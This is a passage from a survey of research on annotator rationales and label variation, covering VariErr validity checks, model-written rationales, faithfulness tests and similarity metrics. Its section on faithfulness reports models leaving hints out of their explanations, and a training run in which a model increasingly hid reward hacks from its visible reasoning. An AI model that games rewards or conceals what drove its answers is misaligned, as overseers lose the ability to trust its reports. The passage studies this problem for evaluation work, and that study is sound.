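A more direct method is to compare two explanations to see whether they rely on the same consideration. Riedler and colleagues did this for their 850 pairs of caption and photo explanations. Each pair came from a single annotator, so the comparison shows how one person's reasons changed with the evidence. The same four combinations can also arise between two people.

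| Label | Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 234 | A girl's age can't be known from the caption or from the photo, so "neutral" both times |
| Same | Different | 157 | "Contradiction" first because a girl is playing and not learning a program, then because her parents aren't in the photo |
| Different | Same | 14 | Nothing establishes that a scene is in Colorado, so first "neutral" and then "contradiction" |
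| Different | Different | 414 | A balloon ride might be a city tour, so "neutral", but the photo seems to rule this out, so "contradiction" |

The remaining 31 pairs were too brief or generic to classify. A second coder checked 101 pairs and agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.74.

When the label stayed the same, the reason changed in 40% of the classified pairs, so a matching label is poor evidence of a matching reason. When the label changed, the reason stayed the same in only 3%.

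The 3% is far below what Hong and colleagues' figures imply. When four labels split two, one and one, five of the six pairs have different labels. Even if the sixth pair always shared a category, at least 40% of the pairs with different labels in VariErr and 45% in LiveNLI must have shared one too. Two differences between the studies could explain the gap. Riedler and colleagues asked whether the consideration itself was the same, a stricter test than sharing one of eight broad categories. The photo also gave annotators new evidence, which would tend to change the reason and the label together.

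Annotators rarely give the same reason for different labels, but these cases are still worth looking for because they can reveal an unclear boundary between labels, as in the Colorado case. A project could find them by comparing reasons directly whenever two annotators' labels differ but their categories match.

### Asking annotators whether a reason supports its label

None of these comparisons shows whether a reason is any good. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) added a second round of annotation to check this in *VariErr NLI*. In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know".

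Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given a reason for it still accepted their own reason. An item could keep several labels, so the procedure removed errors without forcing the annotators to agree.

In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum, and everyone accepted their reasons. A third chose "entailment" with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which everyone later rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two others accepted it. "Contradiction" therefore counts as an error if the annotator who chose it decides, but not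 if a majority of the other annotators decides.

| Labels kept | Different labels | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors still accepted a reason | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those with a reason most other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The authors themselves judged that 188 of the 500 items had at least one wrong label. So some of what looked like human label variation was error, though plenty of variation remained. The rise in alpha is weaker evidence that the remaining labels are better, because deleting labels that other annotators reject tends to raise agreement even when those labels are defensible.

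Annotators may also withdraw a reason because three other people disagreed, not because they misread the text. When judging others' reasons, they may reject a sound one because they dislike the label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites earlier research that found this kind of bias. One remedy would be to ask separately whether the reason is accurate about the text and whether it supports the label.

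The second round can also measure consistency. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr to study how consistent annotators' judgements are with their own earlier ones and with each other's. Projects rarely have such data because a second round takes a lot of annotator time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

### How well models do this check

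Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether models could find the labels that annotators had withdrawn. GPT-4 was the best of the models. It clearly outperformed older error-detection methods but did not do as well as people.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) used models instead of people for both rounds. Four open models from 2024 wrote reasons for each possible label, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each reason supported its label. The models found reasons for almost every label, about three per item compared with 1.76 for people, so identifying errors depended mostly on the scoring. Average scores were high, between 0.71 and 0.85, when the models saw one reason at a time, and fell when they could compare a reason with the alternatives.

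The best of the twelve combinations of model and prompt was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was given reasons from all four models. Annotators had withdrawn 31 of the 100 labels it rated least credible. Picking labels at random would have found about 15, and an older method that tracks how a classifier learns each example found about 24. The smaller models mostly did little better than chance. A project could use the best system to choose which labels to recheck, but not to delete labels automatically, because the annotators still stood by most of the labels it flagged.

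Zuo and colleagues also used the models' scores to remove labels from VariErr and then trained classifiers on the rest. They report that this worked better than removing the labels that people had withdrawn. In all 24 comparisons with classifiers trained on the unfiltered data, the classifiers got better at predicting which labels 100 crowdworkers would choose, but in 23 of them they got worse at predicting how many crowdworkers would choose each label. The second result matters more for anyone who wants to preserve human label variation, and it suggests that the filter removed some legitimate minority labels along with the mistakes.

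In EVADE, the models scored only reasons that models had written, so the results don't show how well models judge human reasons. A model might reject the label "contradiction" because it didn't generate the annotator's good reason for it.

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on emotional and moral text, but they checked labels without written reasons. They considered a label reasonable if someone who would choose a different label could still accept some reasoning that leads to it.

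Chochlakis and colleagues show a model several labelled texts as examples, then ask it to label one of those same texts. The model only has to copy the label, but sometimes it gives a different one. They attribute this to the model's prior, meaning the answer it would give from its training alone, regardless of the examples. They expected the prior to override a label only when the label was very implausible, so they treat a failure to copy as a sign that the label is doubtful and the model's own answer as a suggested correction.

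Six colleagues checked some of the results without knowing which labels the model had flagged by failing to copy them. For tweets labelled with emotions, they considered 25 of the 30 labels that GPT-4 had copied reasonable, but only 4 of the 30 that it had flagged. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o mini, where they considered 42 of 60 copied labels and 12 of 39 flagged labels reasonable. When the colleagues compared GPT-4's suggested corrections with the original labels, they preferred the corrections in 41 of 56 cases. They showed no such preference for labels that GPT-4 had produced without seeing the originals.

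The corrections did little to improve training. When Chochlakis and colleagues corrected both the training and the test labels, a classifier's F1 score rose by 0.003 or less on two emotion datasets. When they corrected only the training labels, the score fell by about 0.01.

The evidence for moral text is much weaker. On Reddit comments labelled with moral foundations such as care and loyalty, some models copied random labels as readily as genuine ones. Chochlakis and colleagues suspect this happened partly because many of these comments have no moral label, while the random labels always named at least one foundation. They didn't have people check the moral results.

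Relying on a model's prior also creates a risk for minority readings. It is encouraging that the models accepted individual annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even when the annotators often disagreed. But on slurs reclaimed by LGBTQ people, the models did noticeably worse when the labels assumed that the writer was LGBTQ. The six reviewers were all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, so they may have missed some of the same things the models did.

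### Adapting the method to emotional and moral text

Nearly all of this method comes from textual inference, where the instructions define each label by what follows from a sentence. Emotional and moral labels have no such definition, so both the codebook and the validity check need to change.

LiTEx would probably put the reasons given by the two annotators who highlighted "until it cost him" in the same category, Inferential Knowledge, because disloyalty and greed both involve social norms. Its Pragmatic category would cover irony, since it is meant to include a speaker's intention, but it also includes the remark that riding a bike means being on one. A codebook for emotional text should record which cue the annotator noticed (such as irony or a broken promise), what they inferred from it, and whose feeling the label describes. For moral text, it should also record who wronged whom and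 on what ground.

Some written reasons will need more than one code. One annotator may object to an act because it was a lie and broke a promise, while another mentions only the lie. If coders can assign several codes, researchers can count the overlap as partial agreement, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for annotators who chose several labels.

Blind coding is also harder, since a reason such as "she is angry that he let her down" reveals its label. Someone other than the coders could replace the emotion word with a blank. A code for reasons too general to compare is also important. Without one, coders might count "she is upset" and "he hurt her feelings" as agreement, although neither annotator has said what happened.

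In the validity check, reviewers should first say whether the reason gets the facts of the text right, including who did what to whom. If it doesn't, the label may well be a mistake. They should then say whether a reader who knows the context could reach that interpretation. If they say no, that is weaker evidence of a mistake, especially if they lack the annotator's background. In one case from Riedler and colleagues' data, a dog is playing with a football. Two of five annotators accepted that "the dog is happy", because playing dogs usually are, and three answered that nobody can tell. They agreed on the facts but differed over how much evidence they needed to attribute a feeling, so a majority vote would remove a defensible answer.

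Projects also need to take more care when annotators reject their own earlier reasons about emotional or moral text. Someone who rejects their reason about the price of a newspaper has probably noticed a mistake, but someone who found a message hurtful in March and harmless in April may have been sincere both times. Projects should ask annotators why they withdrew a reason, and delete the label only if they say they misread the text or misunderstood the instructions.

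## Generating rationales with a model and testing what they rest on

Anyone who uses a model to write rationales has to decide what the model sees and whether it writes the rationale or the label first. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a rationale can influence the label only if it comes first.

### Three ways to obtain a rationale

Consider again the message "Thanks for remembering my birthday, only a week late", which most people would probably label "anger".

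A model can *reason and then label*, writing a chain of thought, perhaps noting that the thanks are ironic because the friend was late, before it answers "anger". This is the only procedure in which the rationale can contribute to the label, though the model might have answered "anger" without it. Early mistakes also tend to affect the label, so a chain that starts by taking the thanks at face value will probably end in "joy". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites research in which asking for an explanation made the answers less accurate, which is a good reason to compare a model's labels with and without reasoning.

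The model can instead *label and then explain*. This suits a project that has already checked the model's labels and doesn't want explaining to change them. But the model then writes its explanation to fit the label it gave. If it answered "joy", it will probably explain that the writer is grateful to a friend, even if the label is wrong.

The model can also *explain a label that someone else supplied*. This can add rationales to an existing dataset with little effort or produce an argument for every possible label, and some researchers use such explanations to estimate how much annotators will disagree. Like the e-SNLI explanations, they show only that the label can be argued for, not how the model or the annotator would have decided.

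Explaining a supplied label also removes a safeguard. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three raters examine GPT-4's answers to 200 everyday requests. In the 137 answers that contained an explanation, two raters never agreed that an explanation was misleading. Kunz and Kuhlmann checked for this because people can explain wrong answers convincingly, for example by saying that 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 is 11 because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1 + 10 = 11. GPT-4 may have done well simply because most of its answers were right, and a model that has to explain whatever label it receives doesn't have that protection.

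### Expert reasoning and the pull of the prior

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model reasons more like annotators about emotional and moral text once it has seen how they reasoned. The moral data were Reddit comments labelled with six moral foundations. The emotion data came from GoEmotions, whose 27 emotions they pooled into seven groups. They used 100 test texts from each dataset.

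An expert wrote a chain of reasoning from the text to its label for every example in the prompt. A second expert independently wrote chains for the same examples. Six Llama and GPT models received 5 or 15 of these examples, then reasoned about new texts and labelled them.

Chochlakis and colleagues then scrambled the examples. They attached the chains at random in one version, the labels in another, and both in a third, where an angry comment might come with a chain about gratitude and the label "fear". The third version still shows the model the task format and the possible labels, but not how the annotators judged particular texts, so the model's answers are an estimate of its prior.

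On the moral data, reasoning did not improve on plain labelled examples. On the emotion data, it greatly helped the smallest model but barely helped the best ones. Random reasoning chains changed the weaker models' answers. The larger models' answers after genuine examples were closer to their answers after scrambled examples than to the annotators' labels.

This last comparison is weaker than it seems, because two runs of one model share the same training and labeling tendencies and would resemble each other even if the model had learned something from the examples. The second expert's chains are a better comparison, because they show how much the answers change when the model is given different but valid reasoning.

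The experts also judged whether each of the models' reasoning chains was relevant and described the text plausibly, and then whether the label followed from the chain.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Data | Reasonable reasoning | Label follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Genuine | Moral | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Genuine | Emotion | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Moral | 81% | 48% |
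| GPT-4o | Scrambled | Emotion | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | Genuine | Moral | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | Genuine | Emotion | 90% | 98% |

(The paper labels these results "GPT-4o", but its list of models includes only the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that larger models virtually disregard the evidence in the prompt. The 48% figure doesn't fit this conclusion well. The scrambled examples contained labels unrelated to the reasoning, and on moral text the model then produced many such labels itself. It may have been imitating the examples, which would mean it was using them. There was no such effect on the emotion data.

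### How reasonable reasoning misses the point

Chochlakis and colleagues also noticed that the models routinely missed sarcasm and other nuances. This is compatible with a score of 99% because a chain could overlook sarcasm and still count as reasonable under their criteria.

A model could read "Great" as sincere in the sarcastic remark from earlier, "Great, another promise he kept until it cost him". It could then reason that the writer describes a man who kept a promise and calls this great, that people praise those who keep their word, and that the writer therefore feels admiration. This reasoning is about the text, and the label "admiration" follows from it. The later steps can't reveal the initial mistake because they all start from the literal reading.

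Careful reasoning can even make the error harder to spot, because a reviewer who checks each step will find little wrong. Reviewers therefore need to interpret the text themselves before they see the model's interpretation.

### A shuffled-prompt control

A project with human rationales can run a version of this experiment to test whether its model uses them. The test needs four prompts with the same example texts in the same order.

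| Prompt | Labels | Rationales | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Genuine | Genuine | The method under test |
| B | Genuine | Genuine, from a second annotator | Shows ordinary variation |
| C | Genuine | Shuffled among the texts | Removes the annotators' reasons |
| D | Shuffled | Shuffled separately | Estimates the model's prior |

The model labels the same test texts after each prompt, and the researcher counts how often its labels match those from prompt A. Suppose the labels from B match on 90% of texts. If those from D match on 88%, the model would have given nearly the same labels without any information about how the annotators judged. If they match on only 65%, the examples changed its answers. The result for C shows how much of that change is due to the rationales.

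A change in the answers isn't necessarily an improvement, because nonsensical examples may simply make the model's answers worse, so the researcher should also compare the answers with human labels for the test texts. If A matches the human labels on 62% of texts and D on 60%, the examples have raised agreement by at most two percentage points.

With 100 test texts, a match rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, so detecting small differences takes several hundred texts. Shuffling the labels can also leave many of them unchanged. If 60% of the examples are labeled "no moral content", about 36% of all examples will have that label both before and after the shuffle. Choosing examples with varied labels avoids this.

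Chochlakis and colleagues set the models to give the same answer each time, but some current systems don't allow this when they reason, so each prompt needs several runs. It also helps to have someone read the rationales from A and D without knowing which is which. If both sets are equally close to the annotators' reasons, the examples probably didn't shape the rationales, even where the labels are right.

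### Instant and thinking modes

Many newer models can reason at length before they answer without being given examples of reasoning, and users can often turn this "thinking" on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the two modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode. Each time, it gave a verdict, chose an ethical framework from six options (such as utilitarian, where consequences determine whether an act is right) and wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. The models were prompted to give the verdict first, so instant mode resembles labelling and then explaining, while in thinking mode the model does some reasoning before it gives the label.

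| Model | Verdict changed with thinking | Stated framework changed | Average reasoning per answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

A model's reasons seem less stable than its verdicts, which matters if a project wants to keep the reasons. Some of this instability is noise, because even within one mode, a model's three answers named different frameworks on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

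Agreement among the five models hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Madur treats this rise as suggestive, since its confidence interval includes zero. Some rise was likely anyway, because scenarios picked for high disagreement tend to show less on a second measurement. Madur collected no human judgements, so these figures can't show whether thinking brought the models closer to people.

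A thinking model also produces two rationales, the reasoning before the answer and the explanation given with the answer. Madur checked whether the framework named in the answer matched the philosophical vocabulary of the reasoning. They matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The Claude figure is based on only 25 texts that contained any of the keywords, and Anthropic and OpenAI provided summaries instead of the full reasoning. A project should record whether it stores the reasoning, a summary of it or the explanation as "the rationale".

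Reasoning has helped some models with emotional text, though not consistently. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in persuasion, reports that reasoning raised emotion accuracy from 41.0% to 48.75% in the largest of three Qwen-3.5 models. In a smaller one, it raised emotion accuracy from 35.75% to 41.25%, but accuracy on people's intentions fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that the average F1 score on GoEmotions was 38.6 out of 100 with reasoning and 36.6 without. On film reviews, a much easier task, the score fell from 91.5 to 86.7 with reasoning.

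*EmoTrans* (2026) tested multimodal models on how emotions change and found that thinking brought only small, unstable gains. It suggests that the main difficulty may be perceiving the relevant signals. Something similar could be true of sarcasm, since more reasoning won't help much if the model takes a remark literally and never reconsiders that reading.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

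Even a rationale that mentions the right cue may not be faithful, because something else may have produced the label. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by suggesting that one option was correct. The models' answers shifted, but according to Kunz and Kuhlmann, the explanations never reflected the bias.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 more recent models exam questions that contained a hint towards a wrong answer. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

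Both numbers have limitations. The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, and not mentioning it may be harmless in those cases. The follow-up question was also leading. In another condition, Mehta told models to report any hints before answering, and they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. This instruction also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, so asking for full disclosure isn't a simple fix.

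One kind of hint was that a user who is usually correct believed a certain answer was right. Models followed these hints 45.5% of the time and mentioned them 43.6% of the time. Including a colleague's label in an annotation prompt could have a similar effect, so it's safer to leave other people's labels out unless the model's task is to explain them.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that takes account of whether the cue had any influence. The researcher inserts a cue into a text and records two things for each text: whether the label changes (*I* = 1 if it does, otherwise 0), and whether the new rationale mentions the cue (*M* = 1 or 0). The score is the correlation between the two across the dataset:

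φ = Corr(*I*, *M*)

Suppose a researcher adds "only a week late" to "Thanks for remembering my birthday". If the label changes from "joy" to "anger" and the rationale mentions the lateness, the rationale passes the test. If the label changes but the rationale mentions only that the writer is upset with a friend, it omits the detail that changed the label. If the label stays "joy", the model has probably missed the irony.

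Suppose the researcher does this with 100 messages and the label changes in 20. The rationale mentions the cue in 15 of those 20 cases and in 20 of the 80 where the label stayed the same. The correlation between mentioning the cue and the label changing is 0.42. A model that always listed every detail would mention the cue in all 20 cases where the label changed, but it would get no credit because it would also mention the cue in the other 80.

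An older approach compares a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues argued in 2023 that if the answer stays the same, the model reasoned after the fact. But a capable model will give the same label to an easy text either way, so the measure may partly reflect accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) addresses this problem.

### Evidence that explanations carry real information

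*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that models' explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because models generate them by the same process as their answers and have no separate access to how they reached those answers. The best opposing evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which reasons that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

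They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two details. Other models predicted the new answer, first without the explanation of the original answer and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

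However, that advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations. So most of the benefit came from information another model could also supply, such as which symptoms usually matter. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

The average gain was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason. A reader who saw only the first answer would probably have found the explanation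 sensible.

### Training that hides the reasons

Attempts to improve rationales can make them less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that acted on the model's chain of thought as well as its answers. The model sometimes used "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, and the share it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

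Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

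Annotation projects could create the same problem. If a model relies on a writer's dialect to label messages as hostile, and the project penalises rationales that mention dialect, the model may learn to stop mentioning dialect while still relying on it. It would be better to penalise labels that change when only the dialect changes, and to leave rationales out of the penalty.

### Explaining the model or explaining the person

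A rationale that is faithful to the model may still be wrong about the annotator's reasons. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang distinguishes between predicting what people choose, writing plausible reasons for their choices, and explaining why they chose as they did. A model can do the first two without the third. For example, it could predict "anger" from familiar patterns and then write the reason that usually goes with that label.

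Wang therefore asks researchers to test a model's explanation against weaker alternatives that could produce equally good text. One alternative is a model that simply writes a reason for whatever label it sees. A researcher can test for this by swapping labels. If an annotator chose "anger" but the model is told "joy" and writes an equally convincing rationale, then the quality of the rationale is not evidence that it captures the annotator's thinking.

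Wang also wants researchers to specify what the explanation is about, so that they can intervene on it. Suppose a model's explanation is that annotators chose "anger" because of the words "only a week late". The researcher can remove those words for some annotators and see whether their labels change. Wang supports this demanding standard with arguments, not an experiment. The standard is unnecessary when researchers only need a good reason for a label and make no claim about anyone's thinking.

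The cognitive science research mentioned earlier suggests that people misreport their reasons too. Wang argues that this is no reason to check models less, because psychologists already treat such reports as data that need checking.

The reply works when someone only needs to decide whether a label is defensible, because they can judge human and model rationales against the same text, regardless of how either was produced. It works less well when the rationale is supposed to record a person's judgement. A model's rationale is at best an account of the model, whereas an annotator's reason, even if mistaken, is their account of their own reading, and a researcher can question them about it.

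Ten annotators will probably misreport their reasons in somewhat different ways, while one model that takes sarcasm literally may repeat that error in thousands of rationales. Researchers can compare human and model rationales by giving people and models the same insertion test. If annotators' labels change when "only a week late" is added but their reasons rarely mention it, researchers have reason to distrust the human rationales too.

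## Scoring model rationales against human ones

The insertion test needs new labels for altered texts, so it is cheaper to compare a model's rationales with ones that people have already written for the same texts. Researchers calculate how similar the wording is, measure the overlap between highlights, or have people or other models rate the quality of each rationale, but a shallow rationale can score well on any of these measures.

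### Similarity scores and random baselines

BLEU counts how many short word sequences, up to four words long, two texts have in common. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

BERTScore uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, so it gives some credit for "furious" where the other text has "angry".

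Suppose an annotator explains the late birthday message with "The writer is angry because the thanks are ironic." The table shows how three invented model rationales score against that sentence.

| Model rationale | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The writer is happy because the thanks are sincere | 7 | 0.78 |
| The writer is angry because of a friend | 5 | 0.59 |
| Sarcasm, since a late birthday greeting deserves no gratitude | 0 | 0 |

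The opposite reading gets the highest score and the shallow rationale comes second. The only rationale that gives the annotator's reason scores zero.

In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) found the same weakness in real data. Their dataset, CovidET-Appraisals, covers appraisals, people's judgements about their own situation, such as who is to blame for it and whether they can control it. Psychologists use appraisals to explain why the same event can produce different emotions. Someone who loses a job may feel regret if they blame themselves, anger if they think it was unfair, or relief if they found the workplace toxic.

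Zhan and colleagues took 241 posts from a COVID-19 support forum on Reddit. They trained two linguistics students as annotators, who spent about half an hour per post. For each post, the annotators answered 24 questions about how the writer saw the situation, giving a rating from 1 to 9 and a reason in their own words, or marking the question "not mentioned". Both students annotated the same 40 posts, and their ratings differed by 1.7 points on average (alpha = 0.65). Each remaining post had one annotator.

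Zhan and colleagues dropped three of their 24 questions from the analysis because they were irrelevant to about 80% of the posts. The three questions, about fairness, social norms and the writer's own values, were the closest to moral judgement, so the results are evidence about emotional text only.

To interpret the similarity scores, Zhan and colleagues also compared reasons that should not be similar, either for the same question about different posts or for different questions about the same post. The last row of the table shows how GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, compared with the annotators.

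| Reasons compared | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, same post and question | 0.042 | 0.253 | 0.357 |
| Same question, different posts | 0.060 | 0.261 | 0.336 |
| Same post, different questions | 0.059 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| GPT-3.5 and annotators, same post and question | 0.044 | 0.224 | 0.347 |

Reasons about unrelated posts had higher BLEU similarity than two people's reasons about the same post, probably because answers to one question share stock phrases such as "the narrator believes". The baselines may be slightly too high, since they used three random reasons at a time and BLEU tends to rise when there are more texts to match. Even so, BLEU is no use for detecting shallow rationales, because it doesn't separate relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

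BERTScore did put the two annotators first, but their 0.357 was only 0.021 above the higher baseline. GPT-3.5 scored 0.347, about halfway between an unrelated reason and a second annotator's reason. Without the baselines, that score would look almost as good as the human one.

Individual scores are even less reliable. In one post, the writer was dismayed that vaccinated people were still getting long COVID. Two annotators were asked whether the writer had expected this. One answered that the writer seemed surprised, and the other that the writer had believed the pandemic was ending. Both answers explain why the news was unexpected, but their BERTScore was 0.237, well below the average for rationales about unrelated posts.

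A project that reports similarity scores should report random baselines next to them. It could also score one generic sentence per label, such as "The writer is upset about how someone treated them" for every text labelled "anger". If the model's rationales score barely higher than that sentence, their scores aren't evidence that they are more specific.

### Overlap with human highlights

Highlights avoid the problem of paraphrase, because the model and the annotator choose from the same words. Brandl and Eberle had four small open models highlight the words that supported their labels, then used Cohen's kappa to compare the models' highlights with human ones. They included only texts that the model had labelled correctly. The news articles in the table come from a dataset about signs of forced labour.

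| Text | Kappa between model and human highlights |
|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence about climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The scores were highest where a few words indicate the label. Film reviews are short and full of evaluative words, and articles about overtime or violence contain words like "hours" and "violence". For abuse of vulnerability, the words highlighted most often were general ones such as "workers" and "labour", so models had no obvious words to look for. A high kappa on easy texts may therefore mean only that the model can find keywords, which are often missing when a text involves irony or a broken promise.

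Low scores are partly due to disagreement among the human annotators. On the climate data, the three annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another. This explanation is weaker for the news articles, because two people annotated 100 of them and their highlights had an overlap (IoU) of 0.73.

Brandl and Eberle also looked at which highlighted words in the news articles most influenced the models' answers. The human highlights contained more narrative and personal experience, such as "One year I was pregnant", while the models' highlights contained more facts and procedures, such as figures from the Global Slavery Index. They got this distinction from GPT-5 in an exploratory analysis and then checked it with word statistics. If the same is true of emotional text, models would tend to skip the passages readers use to infer a feeling.

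Deleting the words a model had highlighted reduced its confidence at least as much as deleting the words people had highlighted. The models' highlights could therefore be fairly faithful even when they overlapped little with the human ones.

### Blind quality ratings

Because the similarity scores were uninformative, Zhan and colleagues had two crowdworkers rate each rationale without knowing who or what had written it. The workers judged whether it was true to the post, addressed the question, justified the rating, and was useful. The table shows their answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and includes Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

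| | Annotators | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Justification | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Usefulness | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Average length (tokens) | 29 | 58 | 49 |

Raters scored GPT-3.5's rationales higher than those of trained annotators on factuality and usefulness, and about the same on the other criteria. Similarity scores were a poor guide to quality, since Alpaca-7B had a slightly higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3.5 (0.230 to 0.224) but was rated much less factual.

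The selection of rationales favoured the models. Zhan and colleagues included a case only if the three best models had all given a rating within one point of an annotator's. This left 65 rationales from each model and 108 from the annotators. The crowdworkers therefore never saw what GPT-3.5 wrote when it had misjudged the situation. Over the whole dataset, its ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.50 between annotators. Requiring the two weaker models to be right as well probably removed many of the difficult cases.

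When GPT-3.5 judged a situation much as a person did, crowdworkers liked its reasons at least as much as a trained annotator's. They rated the quality of each reason, not whether it matched the annotator's, so GPT-3.5 may often have given a different one. In a smaller sample of 26 cases where all six tested models came close to a human rating, GPT-3.5 had a larger lead over the annotator on factuality (0.88 to 0.68) but scored lower on justification (0.85 to 0.92).

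One example suggests how GPT-3.5 earned some of its points. A student who gets migraines from wearing a mask expected to need one for another school year and asked where to find a more comfortable kind. The annotator and GPT-3.5 both rated the extent to which the student thought other people controlled the situation as 1, the lowest rating. The annotator explained that the student doesn't mention anyone else being in control, and this explanation scored 0.25 for factuality. Zhan and colleagues attribute the low score to a hint in the post that the school decides the mask policy.

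GPT-3.5 missed the same hint. It wrote that the text doesn't suggest other people are in control, and added that the student is simply looking for suitable masks. This rationale scored 0.75. The added detail is true but irrelevant to who was in control, so the rationale is still shallow. Zhan and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's higher scores to its wordiness and to how much it takes from the post, especially when the rating is low.

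Length seems to affect ratings elsewhere too. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that longer explanations of product recommendations got higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from models (0.51). Longer explanations may deserve somewhat higher ratings, since they can contain more useful information. A project could test whether raters reward length itself by adding accurate but irrelevant details to some shallow rationales and checking whether their ratings rise.

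Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared ChatGPT's explanations of implicit hate speech, where the hateful meaning is unstated, with human ones. On a seven-point scale, crowdworkers rated ChatGPT's explanations as clearer (5.39 to 4.68) but not significantly more informative. The comparison was uneven because ChatGPT had written a sentence explaining its verdict, while the human "explanations" only stated what a tweet implied. One of these, "non-white people are enemies", doesn't explain how the tweet conveys that idea, but it does state the implied meaning, which a shallow rationale would leave out.

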